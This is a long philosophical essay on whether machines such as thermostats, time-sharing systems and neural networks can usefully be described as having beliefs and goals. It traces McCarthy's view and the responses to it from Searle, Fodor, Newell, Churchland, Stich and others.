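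Mental descriptions are less reliable than descriptions in the programming language. McCarthy admitted that they always give "highly incomplete systems", in which no one can fully predict behaviour from beliefs and goals, even if the level below is deterministic. But the first of the six reasons explains why the programming language isn't always enough. It gives complete predictions only to someone who knows the values of the variables, and a user at a terminal doesn't.

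### The thermostat and the stuck valve

The simplest machine McCarthy considered is a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs. In an account reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle says he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy replied that it believed the room was too hot, too cold, or just right. McCarthy ascribed no other beliefs to the thermostat, not even one about whether the heat is on.

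Suppose the setting is 20 degrees and the room is at 20. The heat is on if the room has been warming from 18, and off if it has been cooling from 22. In the mental description, the thermostat believes that the room is OK in both cases, so someone who knows only its beliefs and its goal cannot tell whether the heat is on. A control engineer would say that the thermostat switches the heat at one degree either side of the setting and otherwise changes nothing. This is about as short as the mental description, and anyone who knows the recent temperatures can use it to work out whether the heat is on.

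McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to thermostats was modestly useful when considering them as a class. They measure and represent temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. He would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since describing it this way may help a person fix it.

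McCarthy found more use for mental terms in describing the heating system in his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water, and another controlled when the furnace heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was right. A controller had failed to turn off the flow of water because a valve was stuck. A plumber came once to find the trouble and again with a new valve. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, and he proposed designing one that would know whether its actions succeeded and would report when they didn't.

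Here "believed" and "tried" separate two kinds of fault that need different repairs. But an engineer makes the same distinction between a faulty sensor and a faulty actuator, the part that carries out a command. "The controller sent the signal to close, and the valve didn't move" is hardly longer than "it tried but couldn't". The mental version is more useful to a householder who has never heard of actuators, who can understand it and use it to question the plumber.

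### A job that will not run

Time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, were a more serious case. People used and continually changed them for many years, so the person correcting a fault was often not one of the original authors. McCarthy suggested that if the system won't run a user's program, it may believe that the user doesn't want to run, has just run, or has exhausted their quota, or that the program needs something unavailable. He remarked that people can often test such hypotheses with "surprisingly little understanding" of how the system works.

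The user could test for each belief. If the system believes that the user has just run a program, waiting an hour may help, unless the belief persists. If it believes that the quota is exhausted, the same program should run from a colleague's account. If it believes that the program needs a tape drive and none is free, a version that doesn't use tape should run. To design these tests, the user needs only to know roughly what the system is for and to assume that it acts sensibly on its information.

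An engineer could state the same four hypotheses in terms of records, for example that the system has no record of a request to run, or that it has the wrong time for the user's last run. These reports are just as short and suggest the same tests. As with the twenty-cell machine, "record" may be too specific, but the engineer can use a broader phrase, such as "the system is treating the quota as exhausted". This phrase contains no obviously mental word, although a defender of mental vocabulary might say that "treating as" means much the same as "believes".

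### Robots in the Game of Life

McCarthy's most ambitious example concerns beings that know everything about the physics of their world. Their world is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an unbounded grid of square cells, each of which has eight neighbours and is in state 0 or state 1. At each step, a cell in state 0 changes to 1 if exactly three of its neighbours are in state 1. A cell in state 1 stays in state 1 if two or three of its neighbours are in state 1. Every other cell becomes or remains 0. For example, suppose three 1s form a horizontal row surrounded by 0s. Each end cell has only one neighbour in state 1, so it changes to 0. The middle cell has two, so it stays 1. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they change to 1, and the row becomes a column.

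Conway and the programmer Bill Gosper showed that one can build self-reproducing, general-purpose computers out of these cells. McCarthy imagined several of these computers as robots on the same grid, with programs for studying their world, communicating and pursuing goals, sometimes in competition. Each can know the rules and, if the initial state is finite, have a complete record of it. This gives the robots a metaphysically adequate representation of their world, from which they can simulate any amount of its history.

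However, they can't simulate fast enough to catch up with the present. A robot that updates a simulated grid cell by cell needs many real steps for each simulated one. A cleverer method would not help in general. Suppose a method could predict the future of every Life configuration before it happened. Someone could then build a robot that uses the method to predict whether it will move left at a certain time, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be false, so no such method can exist. The proof resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Some configurations are still easy to predict, such as those that never change.

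McCarthy claimed that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots, and to assume that they act in ways they believe will achieve their goals. He said he had no idea how to prove this mathematically. The robot might have this psychology from the start, learn it from experience, discover how the other robots are built, or derive it from the physics and the initial state. The physics alone would not be enough, because it allows infinitely many robot designs. People are worse off, because we do not know the fundamental physics of our world and could not measure its exact state even if we did.

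The example shows that complete knowledge of the laws and the initial state can be useless for prediction in practice, so the robots need some shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut has to involve beliefs. The proof rules out a method that is fast, exact and completely general, but a robot could use a rough rule such as "robots that have just lost territory retreat". The proof applies to psychology too, since a robot that found out what others expected of it could do something else. Psychology can still be useful only because its predictions don't have to be right every time, and the same is true of other rough methods. McCarthy did have a reason to expect psychology to do better than most other rough methods. As he described them, all the robots have programs for pursuing goals with the information they have, however different their cells are.

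### "Cannot be understood except in mental terms"

McCarthy made a stronger claim in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article for general readers. He wrote that long before anyone builds machines with human capability, we will have many that "cannot be understood except in mental terms". This was a forecast about future machines, but he did not qualify it with "perhaps" or a clause about isomorphic qualities. Elsewhere in the article he was more cautious. He still thought it silly to shout "This terminal hates me!" and hit the terminal, but he approved of ascribing human characteristics to a machine when this says something that people cannot say as conveniently in another way.

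McCarthy's main example is a home climate controller that he thought might go on sale in ten or twenty years. It knows what temperature each member of the family likes, detects who is in a room, and works out compromises using a formula devised by the maker's psychologists. The maker explains the formula in a small-print technical appendix. Someone in an uncomfortable room may suspect that the controller is trying to do the right thing but has a stuck valve, that it regards Grandpa as more important, that it has confused them with Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what they like. A child who could never read the appendix could understand these explanations and say "Tell it Grandpa's not here now".

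These suspicions can also be expressed in technical terms. Perhaps Grandpa has a higher weight in the formula, the sensor has matched the speaker to the wrong profile, or the speaker's settings are missing. Each of these is short, but the child would need to learn something about the design to understand it. If we count that explanation as part of the report, the mental version is much shorter, because the child already knows its words from dealing with people. Whether a vocabulary is required for brevity therefore depends on what the listener knows. The engineers understand the controller well in the terms of the appendix, so "cannot be understood" is too strong unless it means "by its users".

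McCarthy's example of a dog is harder to rephrase without mental terms. "The dog wants to go out" is useful because it is connected with the dog's behavior, what it may do next, and its nervous system, and because it corresponds in an informative way to what we say about people. It isn't shorthand for something the dog did, since a dog can show that it wants to go out in many ways, and it doesn't predict one particular act. Nor is it a statement about the dog's nervous system, which we know too little about. A flag or a record can't replace it, because no one has a program listing for the dog. Machines become more like the dog as fewer people understand how they work, and McCarthy expected mental terms to be most useful for machines that only an expert understands, or that nobody does.

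### Qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones

McCarthy wrote in 1979 that brief reports of a machine's state may require ascribing mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them", meaning ones with the same structure. If someone replaced "believes" with "blorps" and "wants" with "grumps" everywhere, but kept all the rules for using them, the new words would be isomorphic to the old ones. That person would still be using mental vocabulary under different names.

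For very simple machines, McCarthy's claim has almost no content once it allows terms isomorphic to mental ones. On his account, the thermostat has three beliefs, each corresponding to a range of temperatures. When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends a message to the furnace, and when it believes the room is OK, it leaves the heat as it is. The labels "low", "normal" and "high" could correspond to the same ranges and effects, so the claim that we need mental terms or isomorphic ones means only that we need to distinguish three cases. A control engineer's description, with a setting and a switching point on each side of it, has a different structure and works at least as well.

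The claim is stronger for machines that combine stored facts with changing goals. Suppose a household controller stores ten yes-or-no facts about the house and pursues one of five goals at a time. A table of what it does in each case would have 5,120 rows, since there are 1,024 combinations of facts for each goal. We could instead list the ten facts, the five goals and the effects of its possible actions, and add that it does whatever its facts imply will achieve its current goal. An eleventh fact would double the number of rows in the table but add only one item to the list. The list is shorter because it describes information and goals separately and lets any item of one combine with any item of the other. Beliefs and wants have this structure, and a brief description of such a machine will probably need something like it.

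But an engineer can describe the machine's state just as briefly by talking about a world model, an objective and a planner. McCarthy could answer that these are isomorphic to beliefs, wants and rational action, and he may be right. If so, he has shown that people need a certain structure, which the engineer's terms supply as well as mental terms do. He knew there was a gap here, and in February 1977 he told colleagues that he had not yet formulated why he used mental terminology instead of calling these qualities pseudo-beliefs or talking about the presence of information.

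McCarthy's 1979 test counts the ascription of a mental state to a machine as legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Using the same word then lets people apply what they already know about one another. In McCarthy's example, a trip-planning program has to ascribe knowledge both to travel agents and to the airlines' reservation computers, and one concept for both would be simpler than two. This is a good argument for keeping mental words where the machine resembles a person in this way, but elsewhere they will lead people to expect things the machine doesn't do. Several of McCarthy's contemporaries thought this happened often.

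### Wishful names and imagined components

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint about his own field in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which appeared in April 1976, the same month as McCarthy's early draft. According to Dr. Dobb's, he described three mistakes, one of which was the use of "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains these as names, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, that researchers give to parts of a program without evidence that the parts do what the names suggest. McDermott recommended calling the main loop of such a program something like G0034, then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

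McCarthy could accept the recommendation. Renaming everything in a time-sharing system would not change which jobs it refuses, so a belief ascribed to it on the evidence of those refusals doesn't depend on the programmer's choice of names. He was also fairly strict in practice about ascribing beliefs. He thought Daniel Dennett credited chess programs with too much, because their beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and no program of the time could represent a general remark about the weakness of a pawn. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he complained that a useful theory of understanding needs much more than the assertion that a certain program understands restaurants. McDermott's point does count against one of McCarthy's six reasons, though, because a repairer who relies on the structure the designer had in mind will go wrong if the designer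 was mistaken about what the program does.

Edsger Dijkstra, a computer scientist who wanted programmers to prove their programs correct, objected to anthropomorphic talk more generally. In *The Fruits of Misunderstanding* (1983), he argued that it invites people to identify with a component of a system. Since people see themselves as existing in time, they then reason about the program by imagining what happens step by step, and there are too many cases to imagine. If two components take ten steps each, the twenty steps can occur in 184,756 orders. Dijkstra proposed reasoning from assertions about the program's states instead. To prove that at most one component ever controls the printer, one can check that this is true at the start and that none of the twenty steps can make it false.

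Such assertions are high-level and brief, and they cover any number of runs without mentioning beliefs, so they provide the general statements that McCarthy wanted from mental terms. McCarthy could reply that ascribing a belief to a machine also makes a claim about its state, and that no one has to imagine being the machine to do so. Dijkstra was also advising programmers, who can read the program's text and prove things about it, while McCarthy had in mind users whose jobs won't run and who have no text to reason about.

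### Searle's objection to believing thermostats

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that such ascriptions are literally true. He took it to be a metaphor when people say that a door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell", and he argued that we naturally extend our own mental states to tools because they serve our purposes. The sense in which the door understands its instructions, he wrote, is "not at all the sense in which I understand English". To show that a program understands no more than the door does, he imagined following rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that his answers passed for a native speaker's, although he understood none of them.

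Searle also thought that McCarthy's view would remove the distinction between minds and everything else. He quoted McCarthy's remark that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and replied that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is no longer about the mind. He argued that the difference must lie in the systems themselves, since otherwise an observer could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

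In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy replied that he had never meant that all machines have beliefs, and that he was not claiming this of telephones, light switches or calculators. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it and the beliefs satisfy criteria like those in his 1979 paper. One criterion is to ascribe the fewest beliefs that still account for the behaviour, which gives a stone none. A thermostat sometimes qualifies. A child can understand that holding a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compared such cases to the numbers 0 and 1. We would not need a number system if we only counted sets with one member or none, but it would be awkward for a number system to leave out 0 and 1.

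This reply does draw a line, but in a different place from Searle's. Whether it is useful to ascribe a belief depends partly on the speaker, since the child gains something from the candle sentence that a heating engineer doesn't need. If usefulness were the only test, the thermostat would have beliefs for the child but not for the engineer, which would be strange. McCarthy could avoid this by relying on his other test, legitimacy, because an ascription can stay legitimate after it stops being useful. But then the thermostat has beliefs regardless of who describes it, and Searle can ask again whether it has them in the sense that people do.

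Neither McCarthy nor Searle thought that a thermostat understands anything. McCarthy had already written that there is no need to say it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language and not of the thermostat's. But he was willing to call its state a belief, and Searle wasn't. Searle's objection also does not refute the claim about brevity, because a metaphor can be the shortest way to tell a child what will happen to the furnace.

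## The same question about humans, 1974 to 1990

Searle took it as a plain fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Between 1974 and 1990, some philosophers questioned whether people have beliefs at all. They suspected that beliefs are part of a poor theory of human behaviour that neuroscientists would eventually replace. Others replied that no physical description could replace mental words in psychology, however much anyone learned about the brain. The dispute matters for machines because McCarthy proposed ascribing to them the same mental qualities that people ascribe to one another.

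### One law, many mechanisms

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended mental vocabulary while accepting that every event psychologists talk about is a physical event. He denied that the laws of psychology must therefore reduce to laws of physics, and he said the same of the other "special sciences", such as economics.

Suppose psychologists have a law that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce it in Fodor's sense, physicists need a physical kind P₁ that is present exactly when S₁ is, another physical kind P₂ that is present exactly when S₂ is, and a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂. The matches between kinds must themselves be laws, so they have to hold in every physically possible case, not only in those that actually occur.

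Fodor's main example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People can exchange money by handing over wampum or dollar bills, or by signing cheques. These exchanges have something interesting in common, but it isn't physical. A physical description of them all would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought that if it happened to match a single physical kind, "that would be an accident on a cosmic scale".

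Psychology has the same problem. Take the rough law that people who believe their building is on fire, and who want to stay safe, leave it. In Anna, the belief and the want might be a certain pattern of activity among her neurons. In Ben, who lost part of his brain as a child and recovered, they might be a different pattern in a different place. In a robot that obeyed the same law, they would be voltages in a chip. Call these conditions P₁, P₂ and P₃. Each leads by physical laws to its own result, R₁, R₂ or R₃: Anna's legs carry her downstairs, Ben climbs out of a window, and the robot's wheels turn. The physical translation of the psychological law is then

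(P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …) → (R₁ or R₂ or R₃ or …).

Nobody could finish these lists because, as Putnam had pointed out, engineers could build equivalent robots out of almost anything. Philosophers call this multiple realization, which means that different physical conditions can amount to the same mental state.

Fodor also denied that the combined statement is a law, even if each physical condition leads to its result by law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another law that friction produces heat. But he did not think it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

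His account allows psychological laws to have exceptions even if physical laws have none. Anna may faint as she stands up, because her brain is in one of the few conditions that match the belief and the want but don't lead to leaving. Psychologists could avoid such exceptions by stating a separate law for each physical condition, but they would then have no general statement about people who believe their building is on fire.

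McCarthy's reasons for using mental terms all concerned the limits of what people can find out. Fodor gave a different main reason, that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together". He thought that even if anyone could look directly at brains, neuroscience might lack the categories that psychology needs. On this view, explanation requires mental vocabulary, even for an observer with unlimited time and complete data.

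The claim doesn't extend to deduction. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates two claims that reductionists usually make: that physics can explain every occurrence a special science can explain, and that it can explain every law of a special science. Fodor's argument is compatible with the first. Fodor also expected scientists to find, for each kind of system, the physical mechanism that makes it conform to the psychological law. The physical account would still lack a statement of what Anna, Ben and the robot have in common. Lugg thought that, for Putnam's peg, such a statement was only more revealing than the separate deductions. Someone who thinks the same here will not agree that anything requires the statement.

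### Kim on jade

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used multiple realization to argue against Fodor. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds that they are all green, and later learns that every one was jadeite. The tests are no evidence about nephrite, so they don't support a law about jade. Kim argued that the same problem arises for a mental state with many unlike physical realizations. Fodor could not reject the list "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" as unfit for laws but accept the mental term, because both apply to exactly the same cases.

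On Kim's view, psychology breaks up into separate sciences for humans, for octopuses and for each design of robot, and each of these might reduce to physics separately. If Kim is right, a psychologist who confirms a law on thousands of people has no evidence that it holds for a robot, even one that fits the same mental description.

Fodor replied to Kim by asking, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" (recounted in Loewer 2009, *Why is there anything except physics?*). He thought it obvious that very different mechanisms produce the same large-scale regularities, but admitted that he did not know why. One possible reason, for some systems, is that natural selection and testing favour mechanisms that fit the law about fires, whatever they are made of. Animals that stayed in burning places left fewer offspring, and engineers discard robots that burn. No such process makes nephrite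 resemble jadeite. This gives some reason to expect a law about people to hold for machines too, but only where similar pressures have shaped both.

### What happens when three people learn of a fire

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn developed a similar defence in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. According to LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary*, his defence starts from the idea that a law generalizes about the members of a class, and that which classes there are depends on the level at which scientists describe things.

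Suppose one person smells smoke, another sees flames and a third hears an alarm. The physical stimuli are different: molecules in the nose, light on the retina and pressure waves in the ear. One person runs downstairs, one climbs out of a window and one telephones the fire brigade. A physiologist could in principle trace the path from each stimulus to each movement, but ten kinds of stimulus and ten kinds of response give 100 possible paths to describe. If every stimulus leads to the belief that there is a fire, and that belief leads to every response, 20 connections are enough. The mental description also covers cases nobody has studied, such as a person who reads "fire on the second floor" on a scrap of paper.

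The twenty connections would be the same under any label for the state in the middle, such as "state F", so a critic can accept the saving and deny that it depends on a mental word. But nobody can predict from the label alone which new stimuli will produce the state. A note that says "Fire on the second floor" will produce it, while a similar-looking note that says "fire drill on Friday" won't. To predict this, one has to know what the notes mean and that state F is the belief that there is a fire.

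Pylyshyn thought only some behaviour needs this treatment. In an earlier article, also called *Computation and cognition*, he separated functions that scientists can explain only through internal representations from those that physical or biological laws can fully explain. He proposed to tell them apart by asking whether changing someone's beliefs or goals changes the function in a way that makes sense. Someone running from an alarm will stop if she learns it is only a test, but her knee will jerk when tapped whatever she believes.

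### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell made a parallel claim about computers in *The Knowledge Level* (1980). Engineers already describe a computer at several levels, from circuits up to programs. Newell added a level above the program, at which the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. He did not require the knowledge to be true, so he used the word for what philosophers would call belief.

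This level has one law of behaviour, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell added two principles for cases with more than one suitable action or goal. Suppose a household robot wants to get home and to bring milk. It knows that the bus, a taxi and the road past the shop all lead home, but that only the road past the shop leads to milk. The first of these principles selects every action that leads to a given goal, so it selects all three routes for getting home. The second selects only the actions that serve both goals, which leaves the road past the shop.

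If no action serves both goals, these principles do not determine what the agent will do. Newell discussed ways to extend them, such as adding preferences between goals and weighing risks, but concluded that no principle of this kind settles every case. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a beautiful woman whom he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him, but the story ends without revealing which door she chose. Newell held that we could not work out her choice even from a complete account of her knowledge. He called the knowledge level radically incomplete, because whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the level of the program.

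Knowledge-level descriptions also overstate what agents know. They imply that someone who knows a set of axioms knows everything that follows from them, which is false of a student who has just read them. Newell accepted this as a limitation of an approximation. The assumption works well enough for predicting that a person who knows arithmetic will add up a column of figures correctly, or that someone will find the bedroom in their own house.

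People use the knowledge level, even though it predicts behavior incompletely and the program predicts it completely, partly because they often don't know the program. Newell also pointed to how AI researchers talk. When they say that a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing by its present procedures, on its present data, would select the right move. No single run would establish this, because it is a claim about everything the program could compute. Thomas Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, used the same idea to separate programs whose knowledge changes over time from ones that only become more efficient.

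Researchers also specify what knowledge a program will need before anyone has worked out how to store or use it. At that stage there is no program, so they cannot give a lower-level description, even a long one. Engineers could instead list the outputs they want, but Newell thought the list would be endless. Even for one chess position, a player might need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so on the next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on.

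The best reply to Newell uses one of his own remarks. Designers often describe a component as if it were a small agent with its own knowledge. Newell wrote that if they build the system, they must eventually replace all such descriptions with descriptions of the program. So for designers, describing components in terms of knowledge may be a temporary aid. This reply is weaker for a finished machine whose users have never seen the program. It also leaves open whether the knowledge level is real. Newell thought it was as real as circuits, while Dennett, whose view was otherwise similar, left the choice of level to the observer.

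### Everyday psychology as a failing theory

William Lycan recounts that eliminativists in the 1960s mostly targeted sensations such as pain. In the 1980s they turned to beliefs and desires. The best-known argument is in the philosopher Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He held that ordinary talk about beliefs and desires is an empirical theory, which he called folk psychology, and that it could be as wrong as the old view that the heavens turn around the earth every day.

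Churchland supported the first point by writing out some of the theory's laws. If someone fears that something is so, they want it not to be so. If someone wants a result, believes that a certain act would bring it about and is able to do it, they do it, unless they have conflicting desires or better methods. He compared these laws with those of physics, which use the arithmetical relations between the numbers that can replace n in "x has a mass of n". Psychological laws similarly use the logical relations between the propositions, or claims that can be true or false, that can replace p in "x believes that p".

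He then gave three reasons for expecting the theory to fail:

- It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creativity, memory, differences in intelligence, or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. Nor can it explain how infants learn, since it treats learning as storing and handling propositions, which is a skill infants still have to learn.
- It has made little progress. People once explained the wind, the sea and the moon by their moods, and have since given that up. For human beings they still use roughly the theory the ancient Greeks had, and they use it hardly any better than Sophocles did.
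- It doesn't fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience support one another, but beliefs and desires have no visible place among them.

Churchland concluded from this only that elimination is a serious possibility. He allowed that folk psychology might still reduce to neuroscience, though he thought it unlikely.

Churchland answered Fodor with a parody. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, one of which they called mercury. Churchland imagined an alchemist defending this theory against modern chemistry by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state. Anything is in that state if it tends to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other things in the same state. The alchemist would add that many different substances could realize the state, so chemists could never reduce it to facts about atoms. This defence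 would save a terrible theory, and Churchland suspected that philosophers were saving folk psychology in the same way.

The parody shows that multiple realization alone can't justify a vocabulary. Fodor also required that the terms appear in true generalizations that would also hold in other possible cases, and alchemy had few. Folk psychology seems to have more, since Churchland himself called its success in everyday prediction "remarkable". Churchland could still insist that another abstract vocabulary would describe people better. He pointed out that an eliminativist can agree that what matters about a mind is its organization, not its material, and deny only that beliefs and desires are part of that organization.

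His first two reasons are weaker than the third. A theory of why people do what they do doesn't have to explain sleep, just as a theory of chess openings doesn't have to explain why players get tired. Psychologists have also developed the everyday categories. According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, nearly all non-behaviourist models of memory for facts before the rise of neural networks were compatible with ordinary assumptions about beliefs. Some of these models predicted how quickly and accurately people would answer questions in experiments, which nobody could do in Sophocles' time.

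Others deny that folk psychology is a theory. The philosopher Radu Bogdan argued that it is a social practice of collecting, using and sharing information about other people, with no assumptions about how their minds work. Newell's account of prediction is also a problem for Churchland, because it requires no explicit theory of the other person. According to Newell, someone can predict another person by imagining having their goals in their surroundings and then working out what to do. But each reply answers only one argument for eliminating folk psychology. If neuroscientists found a better way to predict and influence people, it could replace folk psychology even if folk psychology isn't a theory.

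### Believing that there are no beliefs

A popular objection to eliminativism is that nobody could consistently assert it. According to this argument, Churchland's sentences have meaning only because they express his beliefs and his intention to communicate. If there are no beliefs or intentions, his sentences are meaningless and so can't be true.

Churchland answered that the objection assumes sentences get their meaning from beliefs, a theory that eliminativists reject along with beliefs themselves. He compared the objection to one that a seventeenth-century believer in vital spirit might have raised. If vital spirit doesn't exist, the person denying it has none, so that person must be dead and can't be asserting anything. This argument fails because the person denying vital spirit holds that people are alive for some other reason.

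The objection is also weak because people often use a theory's vocabulary while arguing against it. A chemist could describe an experiment in terms of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and show that a metal would then have to gain weight when it loses phlogiston. Likewise, an eliminativist can say "I believe that there are no beliefs" because there is no better way to say it yet, and plan to withdraw the sentence later.

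But Churchland does owe an account of what he is doing when he makes an assertion, if he isn't expressing a belief. In 1981 he could offer only sketches, and one of them makes the problem worse. He imagined people taking up a new language, better suited to the brain, whose strings would not be true or false. Its speakers could not say in it that folk psychology is false. Churchland could say so without contradiction because he was writing in English, but the successor to mental vocabulary might have to replace "true" and "false" as well, which is a much bigger change than replacing a theory of behaviour.

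### Keeping the computations and dropping the contents

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed something less drastic. He thought psychologists could still explain behaviour by internal states that combine and cause one another, as the states of a running program do, but should identify these states by their form and their causes and effects, not by what they are about. Instead of saying that someone believes there is a fire, a psychologist would say only that she has a state of a certain form, which certain stimuli produce and which combines with other states to cause certain movements.

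Stich argued that content is too vague for science, using the case of Mrs. T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she said he was assassinated, but she could no longer say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. Most people hesitate to say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, and there seems to be no exact point in her decline at which she stopped believing it. Describing her states by their form avoids this difficulty, because the state that made her give that answer could still combine with others by the same rules, whatever else she had forgotten.

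The case of the two notes about fire is the best reply to Stich. A psychologist who ignores content has to treat a shout of "Fire!" in English, the same warning in Finnish and the smell of smoke as unrelated causes that happen to produce similar effects. Stich could answer that generalizations about content are only roughly true, and are least accurate for young children and people like Mrs. T, whom psychologists also have to study. Both points can be right, with content useful for predicting the behavior of people who share most of our beliefs and form more useful for people who don't.

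Stich's proposal suits computers well, since programmers already describe data structures by their form and by what procedures do with them. It is also a clear example of a compact vocabulary that isn't mental. However, the states it describes still combine and produce behaviour much as beliefs and desires do, so they may count as what McCarthy called qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones. An engineer who used Stich's vocabulary would keep that structure but could no longer easily infer from "it believes there is a fire" what a sensible agent would do about a fire.

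### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon later described a kind of system that lacks even this structure. According to them, common sense treats each belief as a separate state that has a meaning and can cause things on its own. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be reason enough to go to the office. Common sense assumes there is still a fact about which one made her go this time.

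They then built a small neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 digits, the first eight for an animal and the rest for a feature, so that "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true and six false propositions, repeatedly adjusting the strengths of its connections to reduce errors, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two new propositions, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

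If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, such a network has 68 connection strengths and five biases, or built-in offsets, one for each hidden and output unit. Nobody can point to the particular numbers that store "dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many of the 73 numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition contributed to a particular answer.

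Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same 16 propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". Its connection strengths differed from the first network's in many places, and nothing in the differences corresponded to the added proposition. One could train other networks on a few more or fewer propositions, and all of them would store the information that dogs have fur. They called these networks "a chaotically disjunctive set" because, described in terms of units and connections, the networks would have nothing in common that a scientific law could refer to.

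Fodor had suggested this way of putting the point to Ramsey and colleagues, and it is his own argument with the opposite conclusion. He argued for keeping mental descriptions because the states they group together have no common physical description. Ramsey and colleagues doubted that "believes that dogs have fur" picks out a real kind, because the networks it describes have no common description in terms of connections. They reached a different conclusion because they considered networks as psychological theories that compete with theories about beliefs. If a network only shows how a brain carries out processes that psychologists describe in other terms, the differences in connections are another case of multiple realization.

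Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks of this sort turn out to be the best account of human memory, then there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them. They took no position on whether such networks are the best account. Some critics, Dennett among them, doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions. That doubt has not lasted, because today's language models are very large neural networks that answer questions on almost any subject. Whether those networks store propositions the way the small one did remains a separate question.

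Other critics suggested that the small network might have separate beliefs. One candidate was the pattern of activity in the four hidden units, which was (21, 75, 73, 12) when the network received "dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people have thousands of beliefs even when they are asleep. A second candidate was the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They objected that the same connections underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while another is inactive. A third candidate was a code that nobody had yet noticed. They had no proof against this and conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument.

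Even if there is no code, it isn't clear that we should conclude beliefs don't exist, as we did with phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues themselves pointed out that Copernicus showed earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets without showing that there were no planets, and they admitted that whether a new theory corrects an old idea or abolishes it is a judgment call. The philosopher Frances Egan argued in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that folk psychology could be true even if theories based on neural networks fail to vindicate it. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary idea of tables and chairs either, but tables and chairs still exist. One could give up the assumption that there is always a fact about which desire sent Alice to the office, and still use her desires to predict that she will go there.

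The two networks also illustrate McCarthy's point that the difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in belief. At the level of connections, they differ in dozens of numbers, from which nobody could tell what the second network had learned. It is much more useful to say that researchers taught the second network that fish have eggs. An engineer could say just as briefly that they trained it to give a high output for a certain string of digits, but that is uninformative to anyone who doesn't know what the string stands for.

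### Machines that have beliefs when people don't

Eliminativists could be right about people and still be wrong about machines. Ramsey and colleagues cite some of McCarthy's work as an example of models that store each belief as a separate, sentence-like structure. A programmer can delete one of these structures without changing the rest, and can check whether the program used it to reach a given conclusion. Programmers could therefore build a machine with exactly the separate states that common sense attributes to people, even if neuroscientists found nothing like them in the brain.

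Churchland expected engineers to build real artificial intelligence eventually, but he compared the existing search for it to the alchemists' search for artificial gold. Alchemists tried to reproduce the visible properties of gold one by one, and produced things that looked like gold but weren't. He thought researchers who reproduce the outward signs of belief and desire might fail for the same reason, and that we might still learn little about intelligence from a machine that satisfied McCarthy's descriptions perfectly.

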